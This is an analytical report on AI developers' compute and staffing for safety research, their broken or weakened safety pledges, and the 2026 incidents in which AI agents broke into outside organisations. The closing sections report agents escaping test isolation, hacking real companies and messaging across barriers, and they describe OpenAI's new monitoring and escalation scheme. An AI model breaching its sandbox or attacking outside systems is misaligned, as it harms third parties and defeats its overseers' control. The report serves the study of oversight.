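Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, suggests starting with the research that people can check. Experiments can test some of this research, and formal methods such as mathematical proof can verify more. Developers could then use a huge amount of it to help automate the conceptual research that is harder to check. Carlsmith thinks the plan has a real chance of working but could fail because of poor evaluation, scheming or a lack of resources. On his view, the safety share is one of several things that all have to go right. Bowkis and colleagues likewise propose research on better ways to check AI's work, such as breaking a hard judgement into easier ones. That research also takes staff and compute, so their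 argument is as much about how a developer uses its safety share as about how large the share is.

### Discoveries that have to come in order

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from AI, gives an example in *A note about differential technological development*. Suppose aligning a very powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that many people work on in parallel. The other 100 consist of four pieces that can also run in parallel, but each takes 25 years however many people help. If powerful AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If it arrives two years sooner, alignment fails, even if the work that sped it up also completed all of the first 900 person-years.

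The numbers are invented, and he says his real view is more complicated. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* gives Einstein's work on general relativity and Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry as examples of the kind of work he has in mind, where one person thought about a problem for years. A thousand more physicists might not have made Einstein much faster.

AI can shorten such work by thinking faster, which is different from adding copies. To fit 25 years of thought into a crunch time of six months to a year, an AI researcher would have to work 25 to 50 times as fast as a person. Working around the clock would make it about four times as fast, so it would also have to think roughly six to eleven times as fast. That may be possible, but only for an AI good at this kind of thinking, and not where each step depends on a slow experiment.

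The same limit could hold back capabilities research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers cases in which limits on parallel work slow or prevent an explosion of technological growth. AI could partly escape those limits by developing better research taste, or judgement about which ideas to pursue. If capabilities depend on slow, sequential discoveries as much as alignment does, adding AI labour gives neither much of an advantage over the other. Soares's argument is strongest if capabilities can advance through many small improvements made in parallel while alignment cannot.

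### Why the pessimists would slow down

*Could we automate AI alignment research* describes "hard worlds" in which difficulty rises so fast with capability that alignment research can keep up only if progress in capabilities is limited. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026), Pachocki accepts a conditional version of this, that developers may need to slow down when they can no longer show with confidence that their systems are safe.

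Slowing down would give people more time to check results and to make discoveries that depend on earlier ones, though somebody would still have to fund and do the safety work. In Soares's example, part of that work cannot be divided among people, so four researchers could finish it in 25 years but 5,000 could not finish it in two. A developer that accepted his numbers would care much more about the length of a slowdown than about the share of its resources spent on safety, and a 90-day wait before using each new model would hardly help.

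## How much compute safety research needs, and what it competes with

Much alignment research consists of experiments, which need chips, though extra chips do little for research that one person has to think through step by step. The AI agents that developers expect to do more and more of the work also need chips. A developer that wants to give safety a larger share of its compute therefore has to take compute from other uses or rent more.

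### Where the compute goes

A frontier developer uses its chips in four main ways. It runs experiments, from quick tests of an idea to rehearsals for a large training run. It does the final training runs for the models it releases. It runs finished models for customers and, increasingly, as agents for its own staff.

The most detailed public breakdown covers OpenAI in 2024, when it spent nearly $7 billion on cloud computing. Epoch AI based the breakdown on press reports of figures OpenAI had shown investors, which listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The research figure was one year's share of a cost OpenAI had spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years and counted $2 billion. That makes about $5 billion for research and development (R&D) and about $2 billion for serving customers. These amounts are approximate because the investor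 documents dated from September 2024 and included a forecast for the last quarter.

Final training runs took a surprisingly small share of R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs for all the models OpenAI released over about a year cost roughly $500 million, a tenth of its R&D compute spending. For GPT-4.5, Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. The rest of OpenAI's R&D compute went to experiments, synthetic training data, unreleased models and other research. Final runs also took a minority of R&D compute at two Chinese developers, 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. A safety team that asks for chips therefore competes mostly with other researchers' experiments, and only occasionally with the final run of the next model.

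OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. Anthropic devotes a larger share to R&D. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with $2.38 billion going to serving paying customers and at most $640 million to free access, leaving at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

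Neither company reports separately how much compute its internal agents use. OpenAI reported in September that the top tenth of its researchers by model use each used more than $7,000 worth a day at customer prices, while the median researcher used $600 worth. If 1,000 researchers averaged $2,000 a day over 250 working days, they would use $500 million worth a year. Any such figure would soon be out of date, because the researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario of rapid AI progress, the leading company in 2027 uses 5–10% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments, which is 3.5 to 7 times as much.

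The total amount of compute at each company is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, in chips equivalent to an H100:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
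| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's figure is among the firmer ones. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity, and Epoch AI converted this into chips using Nvidia's sales and the power each type of server draws. Epoch's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a second method, based on the $16.3 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year, which gives 1.64 million. The Anthropic estimate rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI guessed Anthropic's capacity. For Google and Meta, Epoch had to estimate how much of the parent company's compute goes to frontier AI rather than to other uses such as choosing advertisements. These totals are now a year old, and Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

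### What an hour of compute costs

The opportunity cost of an hour of compute is what its owner could have gained from the best alternative use. For a developer with customers waiting, this can be far more than the price of renting the chip.

Anthropic's accounts show that in the first half of 2026 it earned $16.29 billion in revenue from $2.38 billion of compute spent on paying customers, or about $6.80 per dollar, up from about $1.10 a year earlier. It also told investors that customer demand exceeds the compute it has. As a rough estimate, then, moving a dollar of compute from customers to alignment research could have cost it almost $7 in sales, six times as much as the year before. The $6.80 is an average, and the last customer turned away is probably worth less. Anthropic would also have saved the commission it pays to cloud companies that resell Claude.

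The safety team could take chips from other researchers instead of from customers. But Anthropic was turning away business while it kept two-thirds of its compute for research and internal use, which suggests that it valued the last hour of compute it gave to research about as highly as the sales it was giving up. Taking an hour from capabilities research would therefore probably lose the company not much less than taking one from customers. The loss is harder to see because the return on research comes later, through a better model.

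A developer could rent more chips for safety research instead of taking them from other work, at a cost no higher than the market price, but this is difficult in the short run. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and pays more per unit for anything it needs sooner. Rental prices had risen about 30% in 2026 by May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand. The market may have turned since then, as The Information ran a headline in early December about unsold servers and falling rental rates. If chips become easy to rent, safety research will compete for money more than for a fixed stock of machines, and should be easier to expand.

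A developer with few customers of its own still gives up income when it keeps chips for safety, because it could rent them to another developer. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity in the data centres where SpaceX also trains its Grok models, according to SpaceX's share prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026).

More productive AI labour further raises the opportunity cost of using compute for safety. Suppose an hour on a chip runs an agent that does $5 worth of work, and a better model raises this to $20. An hour given to safety now displaces four times as much other work, even if the rent on the chip hasn't changed. If that hour runs an agent doing alignment research, and the new model has improved equally at that, the developer also gets four times as much alignment research. But an experiment that needs a fixed 1,000 chip-hours would now displace $20,000 of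 other work instead of $5,000, and researchers would learn no more from it than before. Managers who watch costs would therefore have more reason to cut large safety experiments than to cut the agents doing safety research.

Other work can quickly absorb the compute that a safety measure frees, as happened at OpenAI in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its new model, Astra, to more secure research systems. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Allocation to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. Those percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips in these workloads and that total use dropped by only about 2%. OpenAI didn't break the replacement work down by purpose, so some of it may have been safety research. But the company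 concluded that compute under new controls will "naturally be channeled into alternative uses". For alignment work to get the freed chips, someone must have that work ready and have the authority to claim them.

### One, five and twenty per cent of $50 billion

OpenAI's Greg Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple its 2025 spending. The table shows what safety research would get at three possible shares of that sum, assuming that half the compute goes to R&D, as in 2025, and that an H100 costs $2 an hour.

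| Safety share | Of all compute | Of R&D compute only | H100s running all year, for the share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $500 million | $250 million | 29,000 |
| 5% | $2.5 billion | $1.25 billion | 143,000 |
| 20% | $10 billion | $5 billion | 571,000 |

One per cent would match what OpenAI spent on the final training runs for about a year's worth of models in 2024. Five per cent would exceed everything it spent on inference that year. Twenty per cent would exceed its total compute spending that year, as well as Anthropic's total compute spending in the first half of 2026.

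The table also shows that the same percentage can mean very different amounts, depending on which compute it is a share of. The 6% that Anthropic reported for a week in July was a share of research compute. The same share at OpenAI would be $1.5 billion, or 3% of its total compute. To spend 20% of all its compute on safety without reducing what it uses to serve customers, OpenAI would have to divert 40% of its R&D compute. The 20% that OpenAI once promised applied only to compute it had secured by 2023, which was a much smaller amount.

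These sums are what OpenAI would pay for the chips and don't include lost sales. OpenAI forecasts that its revenue will triple to $105 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which implies about $35 billion in 2026. If half of its compute goes to serving users, it earns $1.40 for each dollar of that compute. Taking 5% of all compute from those users would then cost about $3.5 billion in sales. OpenAI earns far less per dollar of this compute than Anthropic does, partly because so many people use ChatGPT without paying. It may therefore give up less revenue than Anthropic for each dollar of compute it moves to safety, but it has less spare cash to cover the loss, as it expects to burn through $45 billion in 2026.

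The $50 billion figure may already be too low, since OpenAI's spending accelerated in the second half of the year. In February, OpenAI told investors to expect a compute bill of around $600 billion over the longer run, and in July it raised this to $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). One per cent of the July figure is about $8.6 billion.

### Is safety research light on compute?

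Many people in the field think safety research needs far less compute than capabilities research. Theory needs hardly any, and few if any published safety experiments come close to the scale of a frontier training run. Some experiments are very cheap. Chen and colleagues paid $960 in model fees for 48 hours of work by five agents, and the agents' five chips would add at most $480 at $2 per chip-hour. One per cent of OpenAI's 2026 compute spending would pay for nearly 350,000 such projects, far more than anyone could find well-defined failures and good tests for.

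If this is typical, AI labour could help safety research more than capabilities research. Suppose progress in both fields depends on labour and on compute for experiments, but experiments matter less in safety. With a hundred times more labour and no extra compute for experiments, capabilities research might go 100^0.3 (about 4) times as fast and safety research 100^0.8 (about 40) times as fast. These exponents are invented, and nobody has good measurements of either. But if they were roughly right, safety would gain on capabilities even if a developer kept the share of its resources spent on safety the same.

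Anthropic's own research provides the best-known reason for doubt. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), its researchers trained a second network to break the activity inside Claude 3 Sonnet into "features", patterns that correspond to concepts such as a famous bridge or a bug in code. They found millions of features in one layer. They thought it quite likely that they were still orders of magnitude short of the full set, and that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had.

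If "much more" meant three times as much, the search would have cost OpenAI $1.5 billion for the models it released in 2024, or 30% of its R&D compute, and OpenAI would have had to repeat it for the next generation. A 5% safety share would be far too small for that. However, Anthropic's researchers doubted whether a complete set of features was the right way to frame the problem, and a developer might need only some of them, such as those connected with deception. Better methods could also reduce the compute the search needs. The researchers' estimate is for one very ambitious goal, and the field could make a lot of progress without reaching it.

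Other safety research needs a lot of compute because it has to use large models. To test whether a new training method makes a frontier model more honest, researchers have to train a frontier model with it, or at least repeat the later stages of training, and then compare the result with a model trained the usual way. Results from small models may not carry over. Anthropic has argued that it needs to build frontier systems to do safety research on them. If it is right, theory won't be enough, and the compute that safety research needs will grow along with the models.

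The small scale of published safety experiments is weak evidence of how much compute safety research needs, because researchers design experiments around the chips they have. A team with 50 chips will not propose a study that needs 5,000.

### Light research by AI still needs chips

Even safety research that needs little compute when people do it, such as theory, competes with a company's other uses for its chips when AI agents do it, because the agents run on those chips.

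How much of a company's compute budget AI agents would take up depends on what each agent costs to run. At the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, an agent running all year would cost $35,000, and 100,000 of them would cost $3.5 billion, or 7% of OpenAI's planned compute spending, not counting their experiments. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, though, GPT-5.6 Sol spent $3,000 in just over two days, or about $60 an hour. At that rate, 100,000 agents would cost $53 billion a year, more than all of OpenAI's planned compute spending.

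Those are customer prices, which are well above the cost of the chips. Anthropic's serving costs were about 15% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, so $3.5 billion of agents' time might take only about $500 million of compute. The lower figure is the relevant cost for a developer with idle chips, but a developer with customers waiting would give up about $3.5 billion in revenue.

Running an agent also takes less compute than it used to. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could support about 1.8 times as much agent work. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. Epoch put OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10–15% at the end of 2025.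 If OpenAI kept that share and gave 1% of its compute to safety agents, it could run between 33,000 and 257,000 of them. That would be a huge workforce compared with today's safety field, so 1% is a larger contribution than it sounds. But it leaves no compute for the agents' experiments. If the agents needed as much compute for experiments, relative to the compute used to run them, as *Compute Forecast* expects of AI researchers generally, the total would be 4.5 to eight times higher.

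### Who has the data

Developers could settle much of this with records they probably already keep. Large computing clusters usually log which team ran each job and on how many chips. A developer could use those logs to report how many chip-hours went to safety each month, counting experiments and agents separately and keeping the definition of safety constant.

A list of the safety experiments that researchers proposed but couldn't run would be more informative than the share of compute that goes to safety. If safety teams rarely wait for chips, giving them more will achieve little, and a company with a 2% share may be doing nothing wrong. Compute is limiting the research if good proposals wait in a queue for months. A company could also test whether more compute would help by doubling it for some safety teams for six months and comparing their results with those of the others.

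Outsiders can see very little of how AI companies divide their compute. Cloud providers know how much capacity they rent out but not necessarily what it is used for. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. Google and Meta don't publish totals for their AI labs. Denain and Wu found that share prospectuses are the best source on R&D spending, but OpenAI filed its own confidentially and has put off its listing. Academics could show how much safety research is possible with few chips if developers gave them access to strong enough models. The METR researchers working inside Anthropic are probably the outsiders best placed to examine its job logs.

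## What developers promised and spent before the summer of 2026

Outsiders can't see a developer's job logs, so they have to judge the developer by its record, especially by what it did when a safety promise became expensive to keep. The best-documented promise of this kind is the one OpenAI made about compute in July 2023.

### The Superalignment team

That month OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people within four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist at the time, led the team with Jan Leike, who had run OpenAI's alignment research. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’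 AI* (2023).

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for Fortune that the team never received anything close to the promised amount, citing half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI set each team's compute budget every quarter, and researchers who needed more in between could ask for extra "flex" compute. OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. The vice president of research, Bob McGrew, usually told the team, and the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's questions.

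Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, but Leike described the same problem under his own name after resigning in May 2024, writing that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Most of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and then lost his influence once Altman returned. One said the team had been short from the start. If most of the sources are right, the promise depended on Sutskever's standing in the company, but if the team was always short, OpenAI may never have set aside the compute.

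Sutskever left in the same week as Leike. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company moved the team's researchers into its wider research arm. There is a case for this, since alignment researchers may have more influence on a model when they work alongside the people training it. But the move also broke up the only group whose compute anyone could easily compare with the pledge.

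### What 20% could have meant

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, using 20% a year would have put 20,000 of them on alignment throughout the four years, and using 5% a year would have put 5,000. If OpenAI had left most of the work to the last year, it would have used 1,000 to 2,000 chips for three years and then 14,000 to 17,000 in the fourth. All three schedules fit the wording of the promise, and the third would have let OpenAI give the team almost nothing until July 2026 without breaking it.

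A pledge of compute secured by a fixed date also becomes a smaller share of a company's total as the company grows. If OpenAI's total compute had tripled every year, its pledge, on the most generous reading, would have been 6.7% of the total by mid-2024 and 0.7% by mid-2026. On the 5% reading, it would have been 1.7% by mid-2024.

In April 2026, a New Yorker investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported how much compute the team was thought to have received. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it estimated 1–2% of the company's total, according to passages quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. One of the team's researchers said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. If OpenAI's compute really had tripled in a year, 1–2% would be far below the most generous reading but about what the 5% reading required. OpenAI could therefore have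 claimed to be roughly on schedule, though few people who heard "20%" in 2023 would have expected so little.

Murati does not seem to have defended the allocation on those grounds. Farrow and Marantz report that when Leike complained to her, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes the related claim that it kept its better chips for work that made money.

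She may have been right that the full amount was unrealistic. OpenAI spent nearly $7 billion on compute in 2024, so 1–2% of that would have been $70–140 million, or roughly $3–6 million for each of the team's 25 people. Twenty per cent of that year's spending, which is more than OpenAI had promised, would have been $56 million per person. It is hard to see how a team that small could have used that much. But it could clearly have used more than it got, since it kept asking for more, and one of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. The refused requests are better evidence of neglect than the gap between 2% and 20%.

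Leike told the New Yorker that OpenAI's pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool". Amodei's race to the top relies on researchers choosing employers by their safety practices, but some OpenAI researchers apparently stayed because of a promise the company did not keep in the form they expected.

### OpenAI's answer

In the summer of 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI what steps it was taking to reach the pledged 20% or, if it was not doing so, what percentage it did spend on AI safety research, according to the letter released by Senator Brian Schatz's office. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He added that OpenAI had always meant the commitment for safety work across the company, not for one team. Altman wrote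 much the same the next day in a post reproduced in NDTV's article of the same title.

The original announcement partly supports Kwon. OpenAI promised the compute for work on a problem rather than to a particular team, and expected many teams to contribute. But the problem was aligning superintelligence, which is much narrower than safety across the company. Under the broader definition, OpenAI could have reached 20% largely by counting work it was already doing, such as filtering dangerous requests and testing models before release.

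Altman's post also changed the amount. He promised at least 20% of "the computing resources", without limiting this to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If he meant all of the company's compute, the promise in the example tripled within a year, from 20,000 chips to 60,000. OpenAI does not appear to have published any measurement of its progress toward either version. The original four years run until July 2027.

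### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made its best-known promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which set out the safeguards its models would need as they became more capable. The company committed to pause training stronger models, or delay releasing them, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with those safeguards. The commitment didn't reserve any staff or compute for safety. But if Anthropic had ever had to pause, it could have resumed only by finishing the safeguards, so it would have had a strong reason to move people and AI labour to them.

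Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise. Anthropic now promises to hold back its models, where necessary, only while it believes it has "a significant lead". In return, it promised to set public goals for reducing risk and to publish a risk report every three to six months, in which it must state where it missed those goals. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information that matters for judging the risk.

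Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Shakeel Hashim for Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* that Anthropic had hoped its promises would lead to legislation or an international treaty, but neither had happened. He said that if Anthropic stopped training frontier models while others went ahead, it would have no "real credibility to talk about risks at all". Anthropic also argues that the level of danger depends on what all developers do, so holding back alone might achieve little.

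Karnofsky, who helped to originate this kind of policy, gave a different reason: the old commitments created pressure to understate what models could do, without making anyone much safer. A company's staff have a reason to decide that a model has not quite crossed a threshold if crossing it would stop the company's main project. He also thought that very ambitious goals were making progress harder, and compared them to aiming for a world record in a five-kilometre race when aiming for a personal best would produce a faster time.

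Hashim accepts that the reasoning makes sense on its own terms. But he objects to Anthropic writing that it "cannot" commit to certain practices alone, when "will not" would be more accurate, and concludes that voluntary commitments don't work. Karnofsky's point about understating capabilities is Anthropic's strongest reason, but it is an argument against companies grading their own models. Having an outside body decide when a model had crossed a threshold would remove much of the pressure to understate capabilities and leave the promise in place.

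The condition about a lead is vague as well. Anthropic doesn't say how many months would be significant, and the condition depends on what Anthropic itself believes. It still leaves room for restraint. In April 2026, two months after adopting the new policy, Anthropic announced that it was withholding Mythos from general release, and by Amodei's account it then had a lead of several months. But the condition removes the obligation to pause when competition is closest. If Cotra is right that the top companies will be about a month apart when crunch time begins, Anthropic could decide its lead was too small to require a delay. If every developer had the same policy, perhaps none would have to delay.

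Other developers have also weakened their promises. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared successive versions of these developers' policies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Developer | Earlier promise | Position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training or delay release if safeguards fall behind | Delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
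| OpenAI | Deploy only models rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards | Halt a model at the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but possibly adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Put deployment or development on hold if safeguards fall behind | No commitment to a pause |
| Meta | Stop development at the "Critical" level and withhold release at "High" | Continue with "mitigations" in both cases |

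Google DeepMind first wrote that it "would" put work on hold, then that its response "may involve" doing so, and then removed the commitment. Such changes make a company's past promise to pause a poor guide to what it will promise once its models become dangerous. Companies may still pause, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did with some training later in 2026.

### Grades, papers and headcounts

Promises describe what companies intend to do. Some researchers and journalists have tried to measure what they actually do, though with little inside information.

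The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest of these efforts. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

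The area closest to alignment work is "existential safety", which covers a company's plans for controlling very advanced AI, its monitoring of models used internally, its published safety research and its support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ in this area, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. The grades are experts' opinions of what companies disclose, so a company can improve its grade by publishing a better plan without moving any staff or compute. Some indicators elsewhere in the index have nothing to do with resources, such as whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

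In its questionnaire, the institute asked for the approximate number of full-time technical staff on each safety team. Five companies responded, but only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on the immediate safety of its products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or areas of research without saying how many people worked on them. Companies know how many people they employ, so the others chose not to disclose these numbers.

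The index also counts technical safety publications relevant to extreme risks. It draws on a collection by Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices, and extends it to the end of May 2026.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

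Anthropic's eight publications in five months are equivalent to about 19 a year, close to its 2025 rate. METR later estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. If AI had sped up safety research as much, and Anthropic had published the same fraction of it, the count should have risen. But papers take months to come out and vary widely in size, so this is only a weak sign that safety research gained less than capabilities research. Google DeepMind's publication rate nearly doubled over the same period.

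These counts don't show what fraction of a company's research concerns safety. Measuring that requires sorting everything the company publishes. One attempt used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers published up to 2025. By this measure, the share devoted to safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic.

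The fall in Anthropic's safety share may not be real, because the sample left out many posts on its separate alignment blog. The share could also have fallen while the number of safety papers rose, if Anthropic's other publications grew faster. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of work on biology and other sciences, which lowers its safety share without reducing its work on frontier safety.

A larger difficulty is that companies keep most of their frontier capabilities research secret. Suppose a company runs 1,000 research projects, of which 60 are about safety, and publishes half of the safety projects but only 2% of the rest. About 61% of its publications will then be about safety, although only 6% of its projects are. If it begins to publish 10% of the other projects, the safety share of its publications will fall to 24%. A reader would wrongly conclude that safety work had fallen sharply,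 although the company's research hadn't changed.

Headcounts avoid this problem because they include people who publish nothing. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated in March that the people working to make AI safe might fit on "a single transatlantic flight", which suggests a few hundred people. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees by November, so even several hundred across the industry would be a small minority. Olson also wrote that spending on safety roles looked like a rounding error beside the money going into more powerful models.

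Any such number depends on who counts as safety staff, and companies that spread safety work among product teams will appear to have fewer than companies with a separate safety department. This affects comparisons between companies more than it affects Olson's main point, because the total would have to be many times larger to approach the number of people working on capabilities.

None of these figures measures AI labour. Suppose 5% of a company's researchers work on safety. If each of them runs 20 agents and every other researcher runs two, safety gets about 34% of the AI labour, but if those numbers are reversed, it gets about 0.5%. A company could also move thousands of agents from capabilities to alignment without hiring anyone, and publish no papers on the work for months. The 6% of research compute that Anthropic reported for a week in July 2026 is closer to a measure of AI labour,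 but it combines agents with experiments.

### Schedules, definitions and outside checks

A more specific pledge might have revealed OpenAI's shortfall much sooner. The company already reviewed its compute budgets every quarter. If it had also promised an amount for each quarter, the team could have pointed to a missed target by the end of 2023, instead of arguing about how much compute it was due over four years. A fixed definition of alignment research would also have made it harder to extend the pledge later to all safety work.

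OpenAI could have promised, for example, to spend at least 5% of the chip-hours on each of its clusters every quarter on research into controlling AI more capable than people. Counting each cluster separately would have stopped it from meeting the target with only its oldest chips. An outside auditor with access to the job logs could have told the senators the actual percentage. Without an auditor, the public had to rely on people who risked losing their shares by talking to a reporter.

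Anthropic's scaling policy was public and fairly detailed, so anyone could compare the 2023 version with the one from February 2026 and see what had changed. That is much better than learning about a broken promise from anonymous sources, but Anthropic still rewrote the policy when keeping its promise became burdensome. A clear public commitment makes it harder for a company to back out unnoticed, but only a law or contract can prevent it from backing out.

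Companies make some promises that are easy to check, but these tend to be small. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute created for independent research. The sum and the recipient are clear, so the fund could confirm whether the money had arrived. The commitment equals 0.015% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute that year.

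The larger promises made by the summer of 2026 were vague. Anthropic announced its support for a possible pause, but only if other leading developers stopped too, and OpenAI did the same within days. The Future of Life Institute points out that neither company defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Until they do, nobody can show that a company has broken its promise.

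## What developers did after their agents broke into outside systems in 2026

Between July and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly had to choose between safety work and speed, with competitors close behind. Four developers' AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, so those months are the closest thing so far to a test of whether developers will move resources once people can see a danger. The test was fairly easy, since AI still worked mostly as an assistant and was far less dangerous than the systems developers expect to build. A company that gave up two weeks of progress in 2026 might still refuse to give up six months later, but one that gave up nothing would be unlikely to do better under more pressure.

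OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models had also hacked four services that OpenAI did not name. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed break-ins by their own models, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives the dates. All four companies' models attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests.

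### What the break-ins showed about diligence

The causes were mostly ordinary. Meta said its model could reach the internet because of a misconfiguration in tests by the security start-up Irregular. Misconfigured tests also led to the break-ins by Anthropic's models, which dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). At OpenAI, both the barrier around the agents and the barriers between them failed. An independent investigation by METR, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

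OpenAI described its repairs on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It put stronger barriers around software that runs model-written code, cut riskier work off from the internet, removed shared services that an agent might exploit, and reduced permissions that had been permanently switched on. By November it had concluded, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that developers should train frontier models with no live internet access. None of this required a discovery in alignment research. OpenAI could probably have done most of it before July if it had thought the work urgent enough, so the failure looks more like a lack of diligence than a lack of resources.

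OpenAI's monitoring had gaps too. The company had focused on internal use of its frontier models and on its frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

Under the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. If the problem looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This would be far faster than the response in July, but the time limits don't include how long the system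 takes to detect a problem.

Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs. The evidence had been in its records for up to three months, but apparently nobody had looked for it. At six minutes per run, one person would need about seven working years to read them all. AI systems could read them much faster, so even a modest amount of AI labour, with people checking what it flagged, might have caught the April break-in before the later ones happened.

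Google was the slowest to tell the public. Its Gemini model hacked three companies in May, but Google did not disclose this until 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Anthropic published its findings nine days after OpenAI's announcement.

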